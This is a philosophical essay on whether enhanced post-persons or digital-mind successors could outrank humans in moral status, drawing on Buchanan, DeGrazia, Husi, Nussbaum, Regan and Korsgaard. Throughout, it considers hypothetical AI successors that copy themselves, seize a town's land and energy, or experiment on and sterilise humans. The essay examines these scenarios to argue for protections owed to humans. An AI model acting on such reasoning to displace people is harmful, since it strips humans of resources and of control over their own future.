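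Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but disputes Agar's conclusion. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat us. The right comparison is with a world where humans treated animals only as morality allows. If morality required generous compensation for any harm, animals might be no worse off in that world than in one without people, and we might be no worse off in a world with post-persons.

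He also argues that the harm could be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer who can add people to a world that has all the animals that now exist but no people. The people would often have rich and fulfilling lives, but the animals would be worse off, partly because it would become permissible to sacrifice them. It is not at all clear that adding people would be wrong. If it would not be wrong, the harm to us does not settle whether creating post-persons would be wrong.

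Douglas had earlier argued that Buchanan's response to the fear of post-persons fails, and offered a different one. Enhancement might make the unenhanced less immune to permissible harm without worsening the overall distribution of immunity. If 9,000 of the townspeople became post-persons, it would become harder to justify sacrificing them and easier to justify sacrificing the other 1,000. This is not obviously worse from an impartial point of view. Anyone who objects to the gap between the two groups also has to explain why the existing gap between humans and animals is acceptable.

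These replies address whether humans may create post-persons. They do little to help the 1,000, who have still lost some of their immunity and may not be consoled that their neighbours have gained more. If the successors already exist, the townspeople need a reason to think that they have not lost any immunity.

### DeGrazia's dilemma

The philosopher David DeGrazia argues that people who put persons above animals cannot easily avoid putting post-persons above persons. He is challenging what he calls the Respect Model, which gives all persons full and equal status and sentient animals a lower one. He imagines a genetically modified population in 2145 whose members learn ten or twelve languages, see through their own biases, and judge as well under stress as at leisure. Weakness of will is so unusual among them that they treat it as a psychological disorder. They regard themselves as reliable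 moral agents and us as haphazard ones, and they debate whether only reliable agents are nearly inviolable.

Buchanan could reply that we can answer for our actions and dogs cannot. DeGrazia thinks dogs can to a small degree, since we expect a well-trained dog to come when we call and not to bite friends of the family. If a big enough difference in accountability puts us above the dog, a similar difference could put the post-persons of 2145 above us. He is not sure they would outrank us, but he thinks they would have about as much reason to believe they do as we have to believe that we outrank animals.

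Supporters of the Respect Model therefore have to accept a second threshold or give up the first. DeGrazia tentatively favours giving up the first, as unitarians do. Any difference in how we should treat sentient beings would then depend on their interests and circumstances. On this view, if four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four, the people may throw the dog overboard because it loses less by dying, not because it ranks lower.

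Giving all persons equal moral status would spare us the indignity of a lower status but, like other forms of unitarianism, it might not save the fields. We would dislike being outranked, but that is no evidence that we would not be.

There is a better objection to the comparison with dogs. Once a being can follow reasons, we have to argue with it instead of manipulating it, we need a justification if we coerce it, and we can hold it responsible for what it does. Training a dog with biscuits is not a weak form of such treatment. It is hard to think of a comparable change when a being that already follows reasons gets much better at it. DeGrazia also doesn't say how much better it would have to be.

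Agar might answer that such a change is possible but that we would be unable to imagine it. Perhaps post-persons would owe one another a kind of respect that makes no sense between humans. But this additional duty to one another would not show that they could stop reasoning with us and start handling us like livestock, because we could still object. This seems to be the best reason to think that a higher threshold, if there is one, would leave our protections in place.

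Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further than DeGrazia and argues that the Respect Model implies, in principle, that post-persons would have a higher status. Terrill grants Buchanan that nothing ranks above full moral status, but concludes that post-persons would have that status and we would drop to the partial status we now assign to animals. On this view, our belief that we had full status was a convenient fiction.

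Much of Terrill's argument follows from defining post-persons as radically enhanced people who have a higher status than ours. Terrill then says that Buchanan's moral equality assumption "cannot get off the ground", but Buchanan's point was that enhanced people would not be post-persons in this sense. Terrill also calls our capacities rudimentary because they are less sophisticated than a post-person's. By that reasoning, a woman who understands a contract would have only rudimentary understanding once someone cleverer moved in next door, even though she could still read the contract and refuse to sign it.

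### Is the line drawn where it suits us?

Even if reasoning with others matters in the way Buchanan thinks, it is suspiciously convenient that full status begins just below the ordinary human level and that no higher status begins above it. Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, describes the general problem as explaining why all or nearly all humans are equal to one another but not to other beings.

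Gray supports Agar with an argument from the philosopher Stan Husi. Rationality comes in degrees. Suppose the threshold for personhood is 50 on some scale and a typical human scores 60. A human who loses 20 points falls below the threshold and loses an enormous amount of protection, while one who gains 20 points, or 20,000, gains no protection at all. Husi finds this asymmetry too implausible to accept without a compelling reason, and he thinks it counts against equality among humans as well as equality between humans and post-persons.

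The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of such thresholds in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used the idea of a range property, which a thing has if it falls anywhere within a certain range. For example, some points inside a circle are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Rawls based human equality on one such property, moral personality, which someone has if they have at least a minimum capacity to form a conception of a good life and at least a minimum sense of justice. The townspeople and a successor with these capacities would have moral personality equally.

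*Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* (Floris 2023) calls this an influential strategy but notes that one may still ask why differences within the range do not matter. Husi observes that anyone can draw smaller circles inside the first. A successor could agree that we are all equally inside the larger circle, yet draw a smaller one around the beings that never break a promise and leave us outside it. Our equal place in the larger circle would then do little for us, just as having a bank account does little for a customer with only two cents in it.

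The political philosopher Ian Carter tries to explain why we should ignore differences in people's capacities. He argues that once people have a certain minimum of agency, we respect them by treating them as "opaque", attending to their outward features as agents without grading the capacities behind them. For example, a polling clerk checks a voter's name and does not ask how well she understands the economy. An official who scored each citizen's rationality and adjusted their rights to match would be treating them with contempt, even if every score was accurate.

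This reason for equality is sturdier than Kagan's, because it would apply even to a successor that could judge minds accurately.

Husi doubts that respect works this way, because we often show people respect by making an effort to understand them from the inside. He adds that refusing to compare people's capacities only keeps us from finding out whether they are equal, and gives us no evidence that they are. Carter's respect also applies only above a minimum level of capacity. Adults do assess children's capacities, to decide whether they are ready to cross the road alone or to refuse an operation. A successor could say that we are to it as children are to adults, and that opacity begins at a level we have not reached. So Carter may explain why differences above the minimum do not matter, but he does not show that the minimum should be low enough to include us.

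Buchanan and Carter both admit that the lower boundary is vague but do not think this is a serious problem. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* disagrees. A voting age of three is clearly too low and thirty is too high, and we might narrow the doubtful range to the years between 16 and 21. But that range has edges too, and somebody just outside it differs only slightly from somebody just inside. We can accept this when only a vote is at stake, but it is much harder to accept when the difference is between an inviolable being and one that others may eat. No law of nature fixes the point at which a mind becomes inviolable, as physics fixes the freezing point of water.

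The paper's solution is that crossing the threshold raises a being's status only slightly, so any large difference in status depends mainly on how far two beings are from the threshold. It concludes that nobody can consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that they rank far above animals. On this view, a successor could not claim to rank far above us merely because it had crossed some higher threshold. It might still claim to because it was so far past that threshold, unless we gave up our own claim to rank far above animals.

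Christiano (2014) defends the opposite position, that a real discontinuity between persons and other animals rests on rationality. Even so, he thinks this leads to "a fork in the road" about how to treat differences in rational capacity above the threshold for personhood. We could have a good reason to separate ourselves from sheep and still not know how to regard beings who reason far better than we do.

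We can at least test whether people have drawn the line to suit themselves by looking at which beings it includes. Buchanan draws it at the ability to give and respond to reasons. A talking sheep, a visiting Martian or a designed AI with that ability would count, so the line is not a disguised preference for humans. But it excludes nearly all the animals that people like to eat, which suits humans.

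Gray argues that moral status depends instead on vulnerability, which would suit us even better. He thinks much of our vulnerability comes from having so little control over our own minds. He expects enhanced people to gain that control, perhaps through light-sensitive proteins and optical fibres in the brain that would let them switch off anxiety or turn down pain. They would then be less vulnerable than us and so have lower moral status, even if their inner lives were more valuable.

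Beings that are easier to hurt plausibly deserve more care. But if less vulnerability means lower status, a serene monk ranks below an anxious teenager, and patients lose status when a doctor cures their depression. Tying status to vulnerability would also do little to stop digital minds from outranking us, since a mind that dies when someone cuts the power may be more vulnerable than we are.

The townspeople may not need to win the argument about equality. Husi, who rejects equality, distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that every person has certain rights, and that all persons have equal status. The first can be true even if the second is false. Even if a successor ranked far above us and had many rights that we lack, it might still be wrong for it to kill us for our land. That depends on what our rights protect and how hard they are to override, which we can't settle by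 comparing statuses.

### Those below the line

A minimum that protects only persons leaves out many of a town's inhabitants. A town of 10,000 might have a hundred babies less than a year old, some people with severe cognitive disabilities since birth, and dogs and cattle. None of them can give or respond to reasons. A successor that respected only persons would have to leave the adults alone, but it would have no direct duty to spare the babies.

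Their parents' horror would be an indirect reason to spare most babies, but orphans would lack even this protection. One could reply that babies will become persons if they grow up normally, whereas unenhanced humans will not become post-persons unless someone intervenes. Terrill uses this difference to explain why adults owe children more than post-persons would owe us. But the difference does not help humans who will never acquire the capacities of a person.

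McMahan calls people radically cognitively limited if their mental capacities are no higher than those of some animals and they never had, and have no potential to develop, higher ones. Most people believe that these humans are as inviolable as anyone else. Philosophers first brought them into the debate to challenge the treatment of animals. They argued that anyone who thinks it wrong to perform lethal experiments on a human with the mental capacities of a dog should explain why it is permissible to perform them on the dog.

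A threshold makes this problem especially severe because, as McMahan says, the moral gap between those above and below it is "immense". He suggests an intermediate status for beings in the unclear region near the threshold. This narrows the gap for them but does not help those well below. By contrast, Nussbaum's capabilities approach grants entitlements without requiring the ability to reason.

A successor that promised never to harm a person might later decide that humans are not quite persons. We would then depend on whatever protections it gave to beings it did not consider persons. Terrill therefore proposes that we strengthen the protections of partial moral status now, while we are the ones who decide what animals are due. This would not require giving animals full moral status, just as an employer can stop mistreating new staff without making them employers.

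How much this would help depends on the protections. Terrill draws on the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's anti-cruelty principle, which forbids killing sentient beings or making them suffer, except when beings of higher status have "no other feasible way" of furthering their goals. A factory farmer can usually find another way to feed people. But digital minds that had already filled all the other land within reach might have no other way to make more minds, and the exception would then let them take the town's fields.

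## What minimum does the capabilities approach set, and would it bind a successor?

Nussbaum's version of the capabilities approach is stricter than Warren's anti-cruelty principle because it makes no exception for stronger beings that cannot reach their goals any other way. Nussbaum developed it for humans and then extended it to other animals, so it already describes what powerful, intelligent beings owe to weaker ones.

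### Capabilities and the threshold

Economists often judge how people are doing by their income or satisfaction. Sen proposed looking instead at their capabilities, meaning what they have the opportunity to do or be. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, distinguishes these from functionings, which are what a person actually does or is, such as voting or being healthy. In Sen's example, someone who is fasting and someone who is starving eat equally little, but the one who is fasting could choose to eat. A successor that tube-fed the townspeople would keep them nourished without giving them that choice.

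Capabilities also depend on a person's surroundings. A citizen may have learned to argue about politics, but if the government censors its critics, she has the ability without the opportunity to use it. Nussbaum calls the ability an internal capability, and the ability together with the opportunity a combined capability. Her theory of justice is about combined capabilities. A successor could therefore destroy humans' combined capabilities by taking the farmland and the power lines, even if it left every human mind and body untouched.

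Sen uses capabilities mainly to compare how well people live, and he sets neither a fixed list of the important ones nor a level that everyone must reach. Nussbaum sets both because she wants a theory of basic justice. She lists ten central capabilities:

1. Life: living to the end of a human life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: free movement, safety from assault, and choice about sex and reproduction.
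4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with an adequate education and freedom of expression.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and forming attachments without overwhelming fear.
6. Practical reason: forming a view of what is good and planning one's life.
7. Affiliation: living with others and having their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
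9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Justice requires an "ample" level of all ten capabilities for every citizen. Nussbaum offers the list as a proposal and expects people to contest it. She defends including play, for example, by pointing to women who do a full day's paid work and then all the housework, and argues that leisure is part of a worthwhile life. She leaves each nation to work out the details, so the list doesn't specify exactly how much schooling or living space counts as ample.

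Nussbaum says that cleverer people are not entitled to a higher threshold, and that those who need more help to reach it should get more. In *Beyond the Social Contract* (2004), she describes Sesha, the philosopher Eva Kittay's daughter, who loves music and hugs her parents but will never walk, talk or read. A just society would give Sesha the care and companionship she needs to flourish in her own way. If someone like her cannot make a choice, such as how to vote, another person may make it on her behalf. Nussbaum excludes only humans with no agency at all, such as those in a permanent vegetative state. A successor that accepted this reasoning might owe the townspeople more help than it owed its own kind, because they would need more.

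A society owes the threshold to each person, not to the group they belong to. Nussbaum says that many poor people in the Indian state of Gujarat take pride in the state's development although they have gained little from it. Their pride does not change what the state owes them. Even if the townspeople admired everything the digital minds had achieved, they would still have a claim to their own food.

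### Against adding up

Nussbaum thinks utilitarians have done more than anyone else to win recognition for animals. Following Sen and Bernard Williams, she divides utilitarianism into three parts: judging choices by their consequences, adding up everyone's welfare, and measuring welfare by something like pleasure or satisfied preferences. She has only mild doubts about the first, since a theory can count violated rights as bad consequences, and objects mainly to the other two.

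If only the total matters, whether slavery or torture is wrong depends on how the sums come out. Nussbaum thinks this gives the wrong reason for opposing slavery, which is unjust to the slave whatever the total. In the 100-unit example, widespread fear among the successors could tip the sum in the humans' favour. For Nussbaum, the humans' right to live should not depend on that result.

Nussbaum objects to measuring welfare by satisfaction because people and animals adapt to bad conditions. The psychologist Martin Seligman conditioned dogs into a state of helplessness, and they then found it extremely hard to learn to move of their own accord. An animal that grows up in a cage cannot miss a life it has never known, so we cannot tell from its preferences what it has lost. A successor could go much further by raising humans who never wanted anything beyond a small heated room, or by altering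 the brains of humans who did. A utilitarian could object that these humans would be happier outside, but not if the successor had made them just as happy inside. Nussbaum could still object that they lacked nearly everything on her list.

Nussbaum also denies that a single scale can measure everything that matters. Suppose a government takes away a citizen's freedom of speech every Tuesday between three and four, and doubles her health care in return. She thinks such a government misunderstands what a basic entitlement is, because a large amount of one cannot make up for the loss of another. So successors could not take away the townspeople's political rights and compensate them with better hospitals.

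Nussbaum also objects to how utilitarians count beings that do not yet exist. The meat industry breeds countless animals, and a utilitarian has to count the pleasures of these extra lives as a gain before subtracting the suffering. Nussbaum doubts that their births are good at all if people breed them only as tools. According to *Martha Nussbaum*, a set of notes on her book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), her approach is concerned with the well-being and dignity of each existing creature, not with larger numbers. This removes the digital minds' main reason for wanting the town's fields, which was to make more minds.

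### From citizens to elephants

In 55 BC the Roman leader Pompey staged a fight between humans and elephants. According to Pliny, the trapped elephants seemed to plead with the crowd, which rose and cursed Pompey. Nussbaum thinks animals have claims of justice as well as claims on our compassion. We can feel compassion for someone dying of a disease that is nobody's fault, but an injustice requires a victim who was entitled to better treatment and someone who wrongfully denied it.

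In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum starts from wonder at complex forms of life and argues that each has its own dignity and needs. A species norm is an account of what flourishing involves for a particular kind of creature. Nussbaum does not base this account on nature alone, since humans are born with a capacity for cruelty that nobody has a duty to develop. She told Boston Review in an interview that minimal justice requires each kind of animal to have the opportunity to flourish in its own way. *Embracing a new philosophy that demands dignity and justice for animals* (2022), in the Los Angeles Times, suggests an enforceable worldwide constitution for animals, with a list of capabilities for each species and a threshold below which failing to protect them is unjust.

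In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum argues that to suffer injustice, a creature must be sentient, which for her means having a subjective point of view, and must strive for things that matter to it. Someone treats it unjustly by wrongfully blocking this striving, deliberately or through negligence. In *Response to Alasdair Cochrane* (2025), she defends this boundary against critics, arguing that we can harm plants but cannot treat them unjustly, because the evidence suggests that they have no experiences. She adds that we can marvel at an automaton without thinking that anyone has treated it unjustly. But she rejects the idea of a ladder of nature with humans at the top, so on her view being cleverer than an elephant does not give anyone a greater claim to justice.

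Nussbaum also argues that humans share a duty to make the laws animals need, because rights require laws and only humans make them. An elephant does not have to understand these laws or offer anything in return to be protected by them. Her theory is therefore a clear model of what a dominant species owes to creatures it could easily destroy.

### Applying the minimum to the town

If a successor took the place of humans in this model, and humans took the place of elephants, the successor would have to protect everyone in the town who is sentient and striving. That includes the babies, people with severe cognitive disabilities, the dogs and the cattle, none of whom qualified as persons on Buchanan's view. A digital mind would also have claims if it were sentient, but intelligence without experiences would not give it any.

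The humans' threshold would depend on what a human life requires, not on how human minds compare with the successor's. The successor might misjudge these requirements. Crooked Timber's *Nussbaum on the Animals* (2006) quotes Nussbaum's warning that we know little about what a good life is for other animals and are biased in favour of our own power. A successor would have the same bias, but humans, unlike elephants, could tell it what they need, and have already drafted a list.

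The successor would have a duty not to kill or confine the townspeople, take the land that feeds them, or silence their complaints. But leaving them alone might not be enough. For animals in human care, Nussbaum asks for space to move and veterinary health insurance. Similarly, a successor that ran the economy would have to make sure humans had doctors and schools if they could no longer pay for their own.

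A successor would also have to give humans a say in government. Cochrane (2025), in *Justice, Democracy and the Political Turn in Animal Ethics*, worries about Nussbaum's proposal for public offices that look after the welfare of dogs and cats, because a separate office could leave animals' interests isolated and subordinate. A successor's Office for Human Welfare might do the same to human interests. Humans can vote and sit in a legislature, and Nussbaum's list entitles them to participate effectively. If successors built a political system too complicated for humans to follow, as Buchanan fears, they would have to give humans enough help to take part in it.

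In the 100-unit example, the successor must leave the ten humans their 10 units. Total welfare is then 1,900 instead of 2,000, but on Nussbaum's view that is no reason to take the energy. The same would hold if the successor gained 1,000 per unit, even though sparing the humans would then lower total welfare by 9,900 points. A treatment floor by definition applies even when violating it would produce large gains, though utilitarians will think this one sacrifices too much welfare.

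The humans might be entitled to more than 10 units, since schools, hospitals and places to play also use energy. If an ample threshold required 3 units per person, the successor would have to leave them 30 units.

Unlike giving priority to the worse off, the approach also protects humans from merely possible successors, because a hundred successors that nobody has created cannot fall below a threshold. Existing successors might object that reproduction is one of their own central capabilities, since Nussbaum's list for humans includes reproductive choice. But being able to have offspring is different from being entitled to make unlimited copies on somebody else's land.

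### When not everyone can reach the threshold

Suppose the hundred successors already exist and each needs 1 unit to reach its threshold. Together with the ten humans, they need 110 units, but there are only 100. Even if nobody takes more than they need, ten individuals will go without.

Nussbaum discusses a less drastic conflict faced by poor families in Gujarat, who may need their children's wages so badly that they keep them out of school. An economist would look for the best trade-off between income and education. Nussbaum regards the choice as tragic because the children lose something they are owed whatever their parents decide. She takes from Hegel the idea that a tragic choice should make us ask how to prevent the next one. For example, a government could pay families to keep their children in school, so that parents no longer had to choose.

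WellBeing International's review of *Justice for Animals* describes how Nussbaum applies this idea to animal research, where the solution is to develop methods that need no animals. The same reasoning applies to Agar's fear that posthumans would use us to find cures for their diseases. A posthuman who accepted Nussbaum's view could not treat the experiments as a settled right. It would have to look for other methods, and it would be better able to find them than we are.

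When copying causes the shortage, planning ahead mainly means making fewer copies. If the available energy can support only 90 successors and the ten humans, creating a 91st will push someone below the threshold.

A guaranteed minimum might not be enough to stop the copying. In *Can Applied Ethics Lead to Justice for Animals?*, Crary and Gruen (2025) accuse Nussbaum of treating the present economic order as basically acceptable, although its pursuit of profit harms so many animals. Nussbaum answers that she considers every nation's laws grossly unjust to animals. But their criticism has force here. If the economy rewards whoever copies fastest, successors will keep pushing against the minimum, and someone will have to change the incentives as well as guarantee the town's food.

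Planning ahead also can't help once 110 beings exist. The successors outnumber the humans ten to one, but favoring them for that reason would bring back the adding up of interests across individuals that Nussbaum rejects. A lottery would treat everyone equally, though the humans could complain that they did nothing to cause the shortage. The newest copies could say the same, since they did not choose to be created. Nussbaum's theory implies that whoever made the copies acted wrongly, but it does not settle which ten beings should lose their energy.

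### Does it apply only to human governments?

Nussbaum wrote her theory for humans. The Balzan Foundation's *Nussbaum Research Project Update 2025* (2025) describes her list as a template for national constitutions. A successor that had never belonged to a human state might say that the theory was not addressed to it.

But Nussbaum assigns duties to humans because only humans make laws. If successors took over lawmaking, they would have those duties for the same reason. Humans would not have to belong to the successors' political community to be owed them. When Cochrane complained that Nussbaum had not made clear which animals belong to which communities, she replied that all sentient animals are "citizens of our world". She added that her theory concerns the goals of justice and does not prescribe a political structure. Sentient humans would still be citizens of the world if successors governed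 it.

Nussbaum also distinguishes the question of who makes the principles from the question of whom they protect. She thinks social contract theories treat these as one question, because they imagine people choosing principles for themselves. If the two questions are separate, humans could have claims under laws they were too slow or too weak to help write.

In another passage that Crooked Timber quotes, Nussbaum says we can expect humans to learn to restrain their violence, but we cannot expect as much of tigers. A successor would presumably have at least as much self-control as a human, so it could not excuse its violence by comparing itself to a tiger.

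### Whose form of life sets the standard?

Species norms are a less secure basis for the minimum once technology can change what a species is like. OpenGlobalRights' review *Justice for Animals* raises a version of this problem. Nussbaum thinks we should try to stop carnivores killing other animals for food if that becomes possible, even though hunting is central to a lion's way of life. The review argues that if we may change typical behaviour, it is harder to tell when we are intruding on an animal's life and when the animal should adapt. A successor could similarly say that humans should adapt to life without fields.

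Nussbaum could reply that species norms always involve a judgment about which activities are good. Hunting kills other animals, which is a reason to replace it, and that reason doesn't apply to going to school. A successor could therefore use her argument about lions to stop the townspeople from eating their cattle, but not to close their schools.

Enhancement also makes it unclear which species norm applies. Nussbaum wants people with cognitive disabilities to have the same capabilities as everyone else. If most humans became posthuman and the species norm rose with them, an unenhanced person might count as disabled and be entitled to enhancement. But if posthumans were a separate species, that person would be entitled only to the old human threshold. The help owed to an unenhanced person would depend on how biologists classified posthumans, which seems arbitrary.

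An AI that engineers designed from scratch might be the only one of its kind, with no species to supply a norm. McMahan's superchimp does have a species, but the norm for chimpanzees would not entitle it to go to school. We could avoid both problems by basing the minimum on each individual's own powers instead of its species. But that would weaken Sesha's claims, since the species norm entitles her to the same capabilities as other people. A defender could use whichever standard gives an individual more. This would protect Sesha and the superchimp, but it would also let a successor with extraordinary powers claim a correspondingly high minimum.

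Goldin (2026), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, instead uses the approach to decide how far humans should change themselves. Like the bioethicist Leon Kass, he wants to set limits on transhumanism. Kass treats widespread repugnance as evidence that something is wrong, but Goldin points out that many people once felt repugnance at interracial marriage. He thinks Nussbaum's capabilities offer a better test because they rest on what people in many cultures value.

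By this test, Goldin would oppose merging humans into a hive mind, because its members could no longer form their own thoughts or plan their own lives. He would welcome drugs that restored someone's emotional balance, but not drugs that removed every unpleasant emotion. He suggests that engineered super-athletes might threaten the capability for play by destroying sport in its current form. He does not object to artificial limbs, or to brain implants that treat disorders such as aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

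Nussbaum's theory may not support all these limits. She protects the opportunity to live in certain ways, and lets people decide whether to use it. Someone who freely joined a hive mind might be like someone who freely fasts. Goldin could reply that a person who fasts can start eating again, while a member of a hive mind may be unable to leave. This is a good reply when a merger is permanent, because Nussbaum would forbid slavery even by voluntary contract. It is a much weaker argument for limiting super-athletes, who could leave ordinary athletes free to play among themselves.

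Nussbaum is also friendlier to some enhancements than Goldin. He reports that she welcomes longer lives, while he suspects that facing death gracefully may itself exercise a basic capability. IEET's *We Can Flourish as More than Human*, which favours enhancement, also draws on her account of flourishing. Her list evidently does not settle how far people should change themselves.

Goldin notes that the list depends on what people now agree is valuable, and that many small changes to the brain might lead future people to stop valuing their autonomy. He asks what would prevent the list from changing radically, and writes, "I am afraid that I have no answer." This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the list to stop humanity from changing. It matters less for people who remain unenhanced, because their needs would still depend on human life, whatever posthumans came to value. Posthumans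 could have a different list of their own, just as elephants do.

### A successor with enormous needs

If each kind of being has its own threshold, a successor's might be very high. Suppose the single successor needs 95 of the 100 units for a minimally decent life, and the humans still need 10. There wouldn't be enough for both, and the successor would resemble Nozick's utility monster, except that it would have a claim of justice to the resources.

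Nussbaum's theory offers some ways to resist such a claim. Her threshold is a minimum for flourishing, so a successor that would enjoy a planet-sized calculation could still live decently without one. She says that a human should have a chance to flourish in its own way "provided it does no harm to others", and the same condition could apply to a successor. In discussing lions, she argues that a carnivore does not keep an unlimited right to kill just because killing is typical of its kind. By the same reasoning, a successor whose way of life consumed other beings should look for another way to live.

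These replies work against a successor that merely wants a great deal. If it really needs 95 units, perhaps because its mind would break down with fewer, they don't help, and its needs conflict tragically with the humans'. If it could redesign itself to live well on 90 units, which humans could not easily do, it would have a strong reason to make the change. If it could not, the approach would not determine whose needs come first, so it is best to address this conflict before anyone builds such a being.

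### Above the minimum

Nussbaum (2014) treats her list as only part of a definition of social justice. She does not think equal dignity requires everyone to live equally well. So if the successors had 100,000 units and the ten humans had the 10 they needed, there might be nothing wrong with that under her theory.

In that economy, Shulman and Bostrom's Policy C would also give the humans 10 units. If the economy had a million units, the policy would give them 100, while the threshold would still guarantee only 10. A fixed share therefore gives humans too little when resources are scarce, but more than the threshold does when resources are abundant.

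Nussbaum deliberately leaves the theory incomplete so that people with different religions and philosophies can agree on the minimum and settle other questions through politics. Leaving those questions to politics is less attractive when one side is vastly more capable. But some of the ten capabilities themselves limit inequality, because they require an effective say in politics, property rights on equal terms, and treatment as someone of equal worth. If the successors could buy every election, humans would fall below the threshold even if they were healthy and well fed. It is unclear how much inequality this rules out, because an effective say is harder to measure than a sufficient diet.

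*Amartya Sen's Capabilities Approach* (Yoon, 2021) applies Sen's version to transhumanism and focuses more directly on inequality. Yoon fears that AI and technologies that increase human intelligence will create a large underclass ruled by a technological elite. Having many options would not help people who could afford none of them, such as patients offered only treatments beyond their means. Parents who refused to edit an embryo's genes might even lose medical care during pregnancy. Yoon wants society to guarantee opportunities for everyone and to decide how through democratic discussion.

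Sen's version compares people's opportunities at any level of wealth, so it could give grounds for criticizing the economy of 100,000 units even if every human had enough. But it sets no minimum that everyone must have. A successor could use it to conclude that the humans were badly off and still decide that other goals were more urgent. The townspeople would need Nussbaum's threshold to object to that decision.

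### If successors copied our treatment of fish

Nussbaum's protection of animals has exceptions that a successor might use. She argues that death harms a creature only when it interrupts valued projects that extend over time. In her view, fish live in the moment, so a painless death after a decent life does not harm them. She admits she could be wrong about fish or about the argument.

The argument depends on whether death would interrupt a creature's projects, not on how those projects compare with another creature's. A woman halfway through training as a nurse has a project that her death would interrupt, even though a successor with projects lasting a million years might say that humans live in the moment too. Nussbaum also rejects McMahan's claim that all non-human animals live in the moment, so some non-human animals can pass her test too.

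Newborn babies are less secure because they don't yet have projects. Nussbaum's list entitles humans to a life of normal length, but her account of why death is harmful would let a successor argue that killing a baby painlessly does the baby no harm. In *Justice for Animals* she recommends sparing very young fish in case they have some fleeting awareness of being small while others are big. Similar caution would protect babies, but less strongly than an entitlement. To protect them as strongly as an entitlement would, she would have to say that death can harm a being by depriving it of a future it cannot yet imagine, which would make killing fish harder to defend.

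Nussbaum also allows some killing to meet human needs. Milburn (2025), in *Let Them Eat Hake?*, points out a tension in her view between the entitlements of animals and those of people who can realise important capabilities only by eating animal products. Nussbaum replies that she supports new food technology and humane farming as ways to resolve it. A successor that claimed to need human bodies or land would have to look for similar alternatives, and could not take the bodies or land merely because doing so was convenient.

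Nussbaum's other exception is self-defence. She accepts killing rats that threaten human health or safety, but only when gentler methods have failed. A successor might regard humans as pests if they sabotaged its power stations, though it would usually be strong enough to stop them without killing anyone. Nussbaum suggests contraception as one gentler method for rats. If a successor imposed it on humans, it would kill nobody, but it would take away the choice about reproduction that her list protects, and the town would be empty within a century or so.

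## Do rights, Kantian respect or a social contract give firmer protection?

Nussbaum's account of why death is harmful makes it hard to justify protecting newborn babies. Other philosophers start from rights, respect for rational beings, or an agreement that everyone could accept. Some of their theories protect more beings than hers does, or allow fewer exceptions. But a successor might face exceptional circumstances far more often than humans do.

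### Equal rights for every subject-of-a-life

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) argues that every "subject-of-a-life", an individual with beliefs, desires, memories and expectations to whom it matters what happens, has a right to respectful treatment. He draws the line at mentally normal mammals at least a year old to avoid disputes about harder cases. But he thinks birds also qualify and fish may, so he would presumably give babies the benefit of the doubt.

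Regan holds that all subjects-of-a-life have equal inherent value. This is the value of the individual, as distinct from the quality of the individual's life, which can vary enormously. He agrees that human lives can be richer than other animals' lives, but says this gives humans no basis for exploiting them. A successor with a much richer life would have no basis for exploiting us either. It could not justify harming one human by adding up the benefits to others, so the ten humans in the 100-unit example would keep their 10 units.

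Regan treats emergencies differently. He devised the example DeGrazia uses, in which four people and a dog are in an overloaded lifeboat. Abbate explains in *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations* that Regan applies a "worse-off principle" here, under which we should spare whoever would suffer the greatest loss, even if more individuals then suffer smaller losses. He thinks death is a greater loss for a human than for a dog because it closes off more opportunities for satisfaction, so the dog should be thrown overboard. According to *Direct Moral Standing and Regan's Lifeboat Cases*, he would even save one human over a million dogs.

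If a successor loses far more by dying than a human does, the same principle could require throwing a million humans overboard to save one successor. McMahan's supra-persons, by comparison, could justifiably kill one human only if doing so saved about 900 of their own.

This exception would not let successors take the town's fields just to make more minds, since no successor would die without them. But if a hundred successors and ten humans already exist, and there is only enough energy for a hundred beings, Nussbaum's theory doesn't settle who should go without. Under Regan's principle, the humans should go without if they have less to lose.

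The humans might object that the successors caused the shortage by copying themselves. Regan thinks it matters how an emergency arose. He says nobody is in the lifeboat because someone violated their rights, whereas bringing an animal into a laboratory for human benefit already violates its rights. But a commenter on his preface points out that a medical emergency can also arise without any earlier wrong. Suppose some humans and a dog catch the same fatal disease, and a lethal experiment on one of them would save the rest. If we may throw the dog overboard, it is hard to see why we may not experiment on it. If a plague threatened both posthumans and humans, posthumans might then be permitted to experiment on us, which is what Agar fears.

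Critics disagree about how to repair the theory. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, thinks it is right to sacrifice the dog and would give up the claim that all subjects-of-a-life have equal worth. Abbate would keep the equality and stop comparing the value of lives. Regan considers impartial thinking about moral choices the highest satisfaction, and Abbate objects that oppressed people often have fewer opportunities for such satisfactions, so their lives would count for less because of their oppression. Humans would be safer with Abbate's repair, because a successor that could compare the value of lives could keep humans poor and ignorant and then argue that they had little to lose.

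### Ends in themselves

Kant held that rational beings are ends in themselves and that nobody may treat them merely as means. In *Précis of fellow creatures*, a summary of her book on our obligations to animals, Korsgaard (2022) explains why he left animals out. He thought moral laws come from autonomous beings who legislate for themselves and one another, which animals cannot do. Adult humans can, so a Kantian successor would have to respect them. But it might decide that humans were too slow and confused to help make its laws, and they could then lose this protection.

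Korsgaard argues that Kant's reasoning applies to more beings than he realised. When we act for reasons, we regard ourselves as ends in two ways. We think we are in a position to make laws for ourselves and others, and we think our own good is worth pursuing. The second thought depends only on the fact that things can be good or bad for us, not on our being rational. Things can also be good or bad for animals, so we must treat their good as worth pursuing too. A successor that pursued its own good on this basis would have to treat ours the same way, even if we could not understand its laws.

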